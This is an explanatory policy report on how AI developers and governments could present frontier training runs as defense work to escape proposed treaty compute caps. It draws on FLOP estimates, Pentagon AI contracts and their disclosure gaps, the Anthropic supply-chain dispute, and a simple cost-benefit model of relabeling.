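# Relabeling Frontier AI Training Runs as Defense Work to Escape Treaty Limits

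## Background: limits on training and the military exemption

Relabeling an AI training run means presenting the computation that produces a general-purpose AI model as defense work, so that a treaty's limit on such computations does not apply to it. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted agreements that would cap the computing power a developer may use to train one model. Governments negotiating such a cap may well insist on a military exemption, a clause that places military or national security work outside some or all of the limits, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Several of the largest developers could already point to a defense customer, since Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed contracts with the Pentagon in 2025.

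### From base model to products

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or adjusts them. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, a computer processes an enormous body of text and code in small pieces called tokens. It predicts each token from the ones before it, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not specialized for a particular task.

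Post-training adapts the base model to particular tasks, data or behavior. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers made most of their progress from 2018 to 2023 by enlarging pretraining, which grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and then shifted toward reinforcement learning on pretrained models.

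That second stage can add a lot of capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which predict text almost equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on an index that combines many capability tests.

A developer can also repeat post-training from the same base model as often as it likes. One branch becomes a consumer chatbot and another a coding agent. A third might go to a defense ministry, with military documents in its training data and different rules about which requests to refuse. Each branch costs money, but the developer can make it without paying for pretraining again.

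### Why a treaty would limit training

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of two numbers. FLOP here is a total, like the miles on an odometer, and FLOP per second is a speed. A common approximation for pretraining is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text.

A model that uses 1.7 trillion parameters per token and trains on 100 trillion tokens needs about 10^27 FLOP of training compute. This estimate does not depend on who will use the model.

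The most detailed proposal for a compute cap, a treaty limit on the FLOP that one training run may use, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They argue that regulating frontier training is practical because it takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can find, count and monitor the chips. The draft would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-center chip, outside a monitored facility.

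Finished products are harder to control, because anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it. Rules on products would also come too late, because developers use their best models internally before they sell them. Anthropic's charts, as 机器之心 reports them, include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. A limit on sales would not cover that model, but a limit on training could have stopped it if the run exceeded the cap.

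### One computation, two purposes

Suppose two companies carry out the same pretraining run, one to make a model it can sell to businesses and the other on a defense ministry's order. Both would use the same chips and much the same text. An inspector with access to both data centers could estimate the size of each run and establish that the chips were training a model, not running a finished one for users (inference). Monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft begins with that distinction. But the inspector could not tell from the computation which run was for the ministry, and would need contracts, budgets and some record of who received the parameters afterward.

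Training data are a partial exception, since a model trained mostly on sonar recordings looks like a naval project. But armed forces also want general-purpose models for translation, programming or planning, and these need the same broad range of text no matter who orders them.

A company can relabel a training run as defense work without lying, because it may have a real defense customer as well as a much larger commercial market for the same base model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, views AI development through overlapping "commercial, national, and human" lenses and describes the most capable systems as increasingly vital to countries' security. If serving national security were a treaty's only test for exemption, almost any frontier run could qualify.

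Companies would also have a strong incentive to relabel training runs as defense work. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies the conditions under which a treaty might raise its compute cap, and expects businesses with money at stake to work hard to meet those conditions, whatever the drafters intended. Companies would have reason to work at least as hard to qualify for a military exemption, which would free them from the cap entirely.

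The timing of the claim changes what a reviewer can do about it. In a relabeling arranged in advance, the government claims the military exemption for a run before training starts. By then the company may have a contract, staff with security clearances and a project name that fits the claim. The paperwork is consistent because someone prepared it for this purpose. But the model does not exist yet, so refusing the exemption prevents it from being trained.

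Retroactive reclassification means relabeling a run after it has started or finished, most likely because another state has challenged it. Records are better evidence in this case, because board papers and investor presentations from before the dispute may describe a commercial product, and nobody wrote them with the exemption in mind. The remedy is worse, however, because the company has already spent the money and has some or all of the model. A ruling against the company can only restrict the model or require its deletion, and the company's government may by then badly want to keep it.

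A government in that position could instead withdraw from the treaty, but withdrawal is slower than relabeling, which could take effect the same day. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center.

### The example run

In a hypothetical case, a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and a company with a $200 million defense contract plans a general-purpose run of 10^27 FLOP. California and New York already impose certain safety duties on developers of frontier models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but neither state prohibits larger runs.

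An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that trades exactness for speed. Real training runs lose time to moving data between chips and to breakdowns, so assume 50% utilization, or about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. Then:

- 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP per second = 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 280 million chip-hours.
- 280 million chip-hours ÷ 100,000 chips = 2,800 hours, or about 117 days.
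- 280 million chip-hours × $2 = about $560 million.

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. Scher and colleagues put the purchase price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Over four years of continuous use, that is roughly 90 cents an hour before electricity, buildings, staff and the owner's profit, so $2 is at least plausible. The total cost is proportional to the hourly price, so at $3 an hour the run costs $840 million. These figures exclude the experiments and failed attempts that precede a final run.

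On the same assumptions, a run that stopped at the cap would take under 12 days and cost $56 million. If the Pentagon paid the full defense contract and the company spent all of it on chips, the money would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well above the cap but only a little over a third of the example run. Commercial money would have to pay for the rest.

Comparison with real runs is rough because companies seldom publish their training compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes post-training. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that "most" allows for larger exceptions. He guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable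 5 and 1.5 × 10^27 for the next big pretraining run, which Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates the training compute of OpenAI's older GPT-4.5 by assuming three months on 100,000 H100s.

| Run or limit | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in the draft agreement | 10^24 | Scher and colleagues |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Estimate in Scher and colleagues |
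| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 | McCandlish, reported by 机器之心 |
| Cap in the example | 10^26 | Invented |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10^26 | Guess in the thread by backslashN |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 × 10^26 (16-bit) or 6 × 10^26 (8-bit) | *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* |
| Example run | 10^27 | Invented |
| Anthropic's postponed run | 1.5 × 10^27 | Guess in the thread by backslashN |

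If the guesses are roughly right, the example run is about three times larger than the biggest Claude run of 2026 and smaller than one Anthropic may start within weeks. The two entries for GPT-4.5 also show that drafters have to specify how a cap counts operations, because the same chips working for the same three months can perform twice as many in the coarser format.

The treaty also has to specify where a run begins. Vladimir_Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing base models rather than always starting from scratch. The company in the example could train to just under 10^26 FLOP as an ordinary commercial project, stop, and have its government declare the remaining nine-tenths a new defense run. Whether that counts as relabeling in advance or retroactive reclassification depends on whether the treaty adds up all the computation used to train a model.

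### Proposals to limit training in December 2026

Governments have not come close to agreeing on a cap. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants US legislation to slow frontier AI development but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland (2026) responds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and offers Scher and colleagues' draft as one model for the deal.

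McCandlish's disclosure has weakened the case for a cap as high as 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains. backslashN calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir_Nesov is less sure. He estimates that 2026 methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold, so a model like Fable 5 would still need around 10^26 FLOP, and newer models would need more.

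Scher and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and chose a much lower threshold, along with restrictions on research into better algorithms. However, a lower cap would give far more companies a use for a defense label. At 10^26 a government might face a few claims a year, all for enormous projects, while at 10^24 a great many ordinary commercial models would exceed the limit.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different measure. On November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its record of pretraining loss. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, another form of the same measurement. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the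 loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman backed the idea that developers would agree on a series of limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

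Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections, which 机器之心 sets out in detail. First, loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a loss limit set between them would have blocked the weaker model and passed the stronger. Second, loss is easy to game. A developer can make it look worse without hurting the final product, for instance by changing how the last part of pretraining proceeds, and customers never see the number. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. His evidence for this is preliminary. Across four recent Claude models, Anthropic's automated tests found less misbehavior as base models got larger.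 He would keep loss as an early warning, add tests of the finished model, and place outside evaluators inside the companies.

Other proposals do not cap training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, among other things, that companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers, or that they use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research.

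A treaty could combine a military exemption with any of these limits, and the choice of measure affects how well outsiders could police the exemption. Inspectors can estimate FLOP by counting chips and hours, without access to the model. To measure loss, they would have to run test text through the base model, which a defense ministry is unlikely to allow for a run it has classified.

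## What the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts bought

A company that wanted to present a training run as defense work would first need a defense customer, and four of the largest AI developers gained one in the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. No treaty limits training runs yet, so none of them has relabeled a run to escape one. Their contracts are relevant because a government claiming that a training run was defense work would probably offer similar contracts as evidence.

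### Four awards on the same terms

OpenAI signed the first of the four contracts, which the Pentagon announced in June 2025. According to the announcement, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* (an entry on a commercial site that republishes federal procurement data), OpenAI would build prototypes that apply "frontier AI" to important national security problems, some in combat and some in administration. The award came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is to spread AI through the armed forces. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced matching awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million for each of the four companies.

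The Pentagon's daily contract list, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (Department of War, 2025), names Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, but not xAI. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's current name for the Department of Defense.) The amounts and the description of the work are identical, so xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase. Anyone matching a defense contract to the company that trains the model would first have to work out which company is behind the contractor's name.

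All four awards are other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main body of US procurement rules. HigherGov's entries also list them as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, which govern how a contractor divides its spending between government work and everything else. The Pentagon agreed to fixed amounts, so the price does not depend on what the companies spend. A company might complete one of these contracts without having to tell the government how many chip-hours it used for the work.

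Under section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, the Pentagon may follow a prototype agreement with a production contract without holding a new competition, provided that companies competed for the original award and the winner completed the prototype successfully. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed, so any of the four companies that completes its prototype successfully could receive a much larger production contract without bidding against others.

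The announcements gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date. However, Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and HigherGov lists end dates in the summer of 2027 for all four contracts.

The companies described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote mostly about administration, such as helping service members get health care and analyzing military purchasing data. It also mentioned cyber defense. Anthropic promised working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data." In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), Google offered the Pentagon its cloud services, including its specialized AI chips and software for building agents. According to Fortune (2025), xAI planned custom models for national security customers, which would run in classified environments.

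Fine-tuning is a form of post-training, so Anthropic's promise requires an existing base model. "Custom model" is a vaguer term that could mean anything from a new set of refusal rules to a model trained from scratch. xAI and OpenAI both offered custom models, OpenAI "on a limited basis," but neither specified which kind it meant.

The Pentagon was clearer about where the models would come from. CDAO described a "commercial-first approach" and said the awards would help it develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. Its chief, Doug Matty, spoke of using "commercially available solutions." A government that later tried to present the base model as a defense project would have to account for these statements.

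### Ceiling and obligated amount

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay under an agreement. The obligated amount is the money the Pentagon has legally committed, which for these awards started at about 1% of the ceiling.

| Company | Start | Ceiling | Obligated | End date | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,999 | June 15, 2027 | March 31, 2026 |
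| Anthropic | July 15, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 | August 15, 2025 |
| Google | July 15, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 | August 15, 2025 |
| xAI (AIQ Phase LLC) | July 15, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 | August 15, 2025 |

OpenAI's award began at $1,999,998. By the end of March 2026, it had grown by one dollar and its end date had moved back a year. The latest figures for the other three companies come from HigherGov entries dating from August 2025: *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google, and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase. The Pentagon may have committed more since then. On these figures, the four awards total just under $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

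The initial $2 million award could not have paid to train a frontier base model, even if OpenAI had spent all of it on compute. At the $2 an hour assumed for the example run, it would rent an H100 for a million hours, enough for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than the estimated training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small model, and about 0.4% of the compute in the example run.

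In *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, Breaking Defense expected the award to be more substantial than it turned out to be. Many large Pentagon technology contracts have huge advertised values, but the money is spread over as much as a decade and only a small part is guaranteed. OpenAI's award seemed different because it had a one-year timetable, but after the extension and the extra dollar, it looks much more like those contracts. Breaking Defense also calculated that the full $200 million would equal just 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time.

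OpenAI was paid more under a less famous contract, a $3.5 million agreement with the military's cyberwarfare command that Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists the subject as "AI platform training," which someone searching for defense training runs could easily misread as model training. Its product code, U012, is for education and training services, so the command was apparently paying for lessons in how to use the software. The four frontier awards have the code DA10, which covers business software sold as a service, but their money came from the Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation. A reviewer could therefore take them for research projects from the budget line alone, or for software subscriptions from the product code alone.

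### Disclosure

Other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. Poulson explains that the public could look them up in a separate procurement database. In late February 2026, its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where they need a government login. Automated queries to the old system still worked when Poulson wrote, but SAM.gov limits them heavily.

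Officials can also withdraw published records. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon deleted the public entries for roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. The largest was a $142 million contract under Project Maven, which applies AI to drone and satellite imagery. A defense official justified the deletions by citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules.

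The databases have also contained fake records. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI and privately reported the weakness. He told Poulson that he could have entered any amount. A foreign government checking a claimed defense run against these databases would therefore be relying on records that the claimant can delete and outsiders can falsify.

### The work in the documents

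Most of what outsiders know about the contracts' contents comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has posted them on its website. The government heavily redacted many of the pages, which include the 2025 agreements and later amendments.

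All four companies agreed to build prototypes and to provide access to their best language models. Much of the remaining work that Biddle describes consists of meetings and advice. The companies would:

- brief the Pentagon on how well frontier models perform and what future ones might do;
- comment on its strategy for adopting AI;
- forecast the risks of their own coming products;
- hold seminars for military staff;
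- take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies could receive test datasets for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats to inform how they developed and released their technology.

The paperwork for all four companies contains one phrase that comes closer to training. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This most naturally means adjusting models the companies already had. But a company's next base model is also, loosely, a refinement of its last one, and military feedback might well influence it. A government that wanted a contractual basis for an exempt training run could accurately quote this phrase.

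Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told Biddle that the companies are far more closely integrated into military AI development than people had understood. The documents support this for advice and engineering. They also show that the Pentagon would hear about planned frontier models before the public did, so a company and its government could correspond for years about a model the company was building for the commercial market anyway. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, objects to the forecasting work in particular, because a company that reports on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest.

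Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, the items or services a contractor must provide. The government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause

One document appeared to show the Pentagon ordering a different kind of model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* cites a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. That version lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the deliverables and defines these mission models as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates," meaning they would seldom decline a request. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate page on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

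OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the final agreement does not contain it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

The government gave conflicting answers about whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no page it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said the document was not final. The lawyer promised the correct one but gave no date. The next version, which OpenAI signed on February 27, still has the heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

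Quite possibly, OpenAI is right and someone sent The Intercept the wrong file. Even if not, the clause describes post-training, which requires no new base model. The clause is better evidence of a problem for reviewers, since a government lawyer with full access to the records could not reliably say which version of a contract was in force.

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the chronology from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use." On February 24, he gave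 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.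 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

According to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, Justice Department lawyers told the San Francisco court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If so, it would also be hard to check that a company had trained a model to the Pentagon's specifications.

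The military replaced Claude fairly quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Michael said relying on a single supplier had been a mistake. Maven users reportedly liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so he had reason to describe the change favorably. But if the Pentagon can swap one company's model for another's in about six months, a government will struggle to argue that national defense depends on a particular company's training run. It could still argue that it needs at least one American model at the frontier, whoever trains it.

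### From prototypes to classified networks

The 2025 agreements were for prototypes, but some of the companies' models were already in military use. When Anthropic announced its award, Claude was running on classified networks through Palantir, a data analytics contractor. According to Poulson, Claude supported the Maven targeting system in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. These uses show that the Pentagon valued Claude, but not that Anthropic trained Claude's base model for the Pentagon.

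OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes." OpenAI says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and involve its own cleared staff. It also said it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. On March 2, it announced additional wording against domestic surveillance.

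These terms all govern what the Pentagon may do with a model and where the model runs. The version of the contract that The Intercept obtained adds that OpenAI engineers can work alongside military units, including combatant commands. It also contains a section headed "System Oversight," which the government fully redacted. None of OpenAI's published terms covers how it trains base models.

More companies followed on May 1. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight companies. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SpaceX was included because it had merged with xAI, and it was unclear what products the agreements covered. Nvidia makes models but is better known for chips, and Amazon Web Services rents out computing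 power, so a company could hold a classified AI agreement without supplying a model.

The Pentagon has a separate platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 and had 1.3 million users within five months. Google's Gemini was available there first, and ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls the new models ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government and describes them as tailored to military users.

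How the companies tailored the models is not public. They may have done more post-training on military tasks, or only changed the instructions and the hosting. Some users were unimpressed with GenAI.mil. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, partly because the platform did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email.

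### Training on classified data

A plan that MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 goes further than any of the published agreements. Until then, models could read classified documents that users gave them, but they were not trained on those documents. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon now wants companies to train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. A company would bring a copy of an existing model to a data center that the government has approved for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with security clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials would first test the approach on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

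Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely suppliers. In the article, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warns that if the whole department shared one such model, it might reveal secrets to staff not cleared to see them.

This is the most convincing example of defense training in the public record. The data belong to the military, and a company could hardly sell the resulting model to the public. It is also likely to be small. Suppose that the Pentagon supplied 10 billion tokens of classified text, several billion words, and that the model used 1.7 trillion parameters for each token, as in the earlier estimate for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The same formula gives:

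6 × 1.7 trillion × 10 billion ≈ 10^23 FLOP.

That is one ten-thousandth of the example run and one thousandth of the example treaty's cap. Reinforcement learning on military tasks could take far more computation, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, but there is a lot of room between 10^23 and 10^26. If a treaty counted only the added computation, a ministry could probably train a military version of an existing model without an exemption. If the treaty also counted the base model's computation, the ministry would need one, because the total would be above 10^27.

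### Whether any contract bought a base model

No publicly known contract paid for training a base model or specified how a company should train one. The Pentagon asked for prototypes and workflows that would use commercial models, and the reported plan for classified data also starts with a copy of a finished commercial model.

The public record has large gaps, however. The Intercept is still waiting for the government to release Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks. Martin's report of the May deals gives no prices. The government has withheld the deliverables it added to the prototype contracts, along with whatever OpenAI finally agreed to about mission models. The Pentagon may also have contracts that it has never disclosed.

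The redactions in any one of the 2025 agreements could hide payment for a smaller base model or for part of a large one, but not for most of a run as large as the example. Even the full $200 million would cover little more than a third of that run. The later agreements may have higher ceilings.

The Pentagon could, however, specify a base model at no cost. A redacted line in a contract could require a company's next general-purpose model to reach a certain score on a military test, and the 2025 agreements already allowed the Pentagon to share such tests. The company would pay for the training run and sell the model to everyone, but would still have a contract that described it as a defense deliverable.

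## Who gains from a defense label and how a run could acquire one

A contract like that would cost the Pentagon and the company very little. The company would want it to get a stronger model to sell, while the government may want a lead over rival states, early access to the model, or the option of denying responsibility for it. Neither can relabel a run alone, since the company does the training and only its government can claim the exemption.

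### What the company stands to gain

Anthropic's accounts, published in the autumn of 2026 before a planned public share offering, show how small its defense income is beside its commercial sales. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 30, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is about $185 million a day. At that rate, the $200 million ceiling of the company's 2025 Pentagon agreement equals 26 hours of sales, and the $2 million that the Pentagon first committed equals about 16 minutes. No customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

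The example run would cost about $560 million, or three days of those sales. A company of Anthropic's size could pay for it without defense money and would value the contract mainly for the exemption.

Anthropic would also have a lot of computing power to use. Nolan puts its spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion in future leases for the same purposes. At $2 per chip-hour, $417 billion would pay for more than 700 runs the size of the example. Under a cap on training, the company could still use the chips to run models for customers. But with this much spending promised, it needs its sales to keep growing, and it would lose some sales if a competitor abroad trained a better model under a looser reading of the same treaty.

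### What the government gains, and why it has to agree

A treaty binds states, so a company's government, not the company, has to declare a training run exempt and defend that declaration if another state objects. The government will want something in return, because it deals with the diplomatic consequences while the company gets most of the profit.

The most obvious benefit to a government is a lead over its rivals. If a domestic company trains a model ten times over the cap and everyone else stays under it, the government has a better model than its rivals do, and the company's customers have paid for most of it. The government may also get access months before the public release, and more say over what the model will do.

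A defense label lets officials deny either the commercial or the military purpose of a run, depending on the complaint. If another state objects to the run's size, they can call it a defense project. If the finished model turns out to be good at breaking into foreign computer networks, they can point out that a private company built it for business customers.

The government gains leverage over the company because the company needs its consent. When the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Under a compute cap, a government could keep a company from training its next model by withholding consent, which would affect every customer. A company in that position might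 accept terms of use that Anthropic rejected in February 2026.

Governments could also refuse to grant the label. A ministry might doubt that the model would help it, or decide that the run was not worth a dispute with another nuclear power. A government might also exempt one company's run but refuse an identical run from a competitor that was out of favor.

### When relabeling pays

Once the government is willing, the company's choice comes down to four quantities. *G* is the extra profit it expects from exceeding the cap, after paying for the training. *S* is the cost of defense status, such as security rules and lost customers. *p* is the chance of an adverse ruling, and *L* is the loss that such a ruling would bring. Relabeling pays when

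*G* > *S* + *pL*.

Suppose that *G* is $5 billion, *S* is $1 billion and *L* is $6 billion. All three figures are invented. *L* has to include the $5 billion in profit that the company would no longer earn, because the left side of the rule counts that profit as if it were certain. The rest is the $560 million already spent on training and $440 million in penalties. Then:

5 > 1 + 6*p*, so relabeling pays whenever *p* is below two-thirds.

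At even odds, the company expects to pay $4 billion to gain $5 billion, so it relabels the run. To deter it, *p* must exceed two-thirds. That is hard to achieve because another state must challenge the run and win. If other states challenged 80% of relabeled runs and won 80% of those cases, *p* would be 64%, and relabeling would still be profitable.

A $5 billion gain is large but not absurd for a leading developer. Nolan puts Anthropic's operating margin at 15%, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges. At that margin, $5 billion in profit requires about $33 billion in sales, or six months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Sales from a better model may well be more profitable than average, because a company pays for training only once. Anthropic's quarterly revenue also rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters.

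The timing of a ruling can matter more than its likelihood. If the ruling comes after the company has earned half of the $5 billion, and the company is allowed to keep that money, *L* falls to $3.5 billion. *S* and *L* then total $4.5 billion, so the company comes out ahead even if it is certain to lose the case. Prices for AI models fall quickly as new models appear, so a developer probably earns much of its profit from a model early. A treaty body that took two years over each case might deter nobody unless it could take back the profits.

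| Invented case | *G* ($ billion) | *S* ($ billion) | *L* ($ billion) | Chance of an adverse ruling needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company may sell the model to civilians | 5 | 1 | 6 | Above 67% |
| Same, but the ruling comes after half the profit | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | Even 100% is too low |
| Same as the first case, with costlier defense status | 5 | 3 | 6 | Above 33% |
| Company expects the model to decide the AI race | 100 | 1 | 101 | Above 98% |
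| Company may not sell the model to civilians | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0% |

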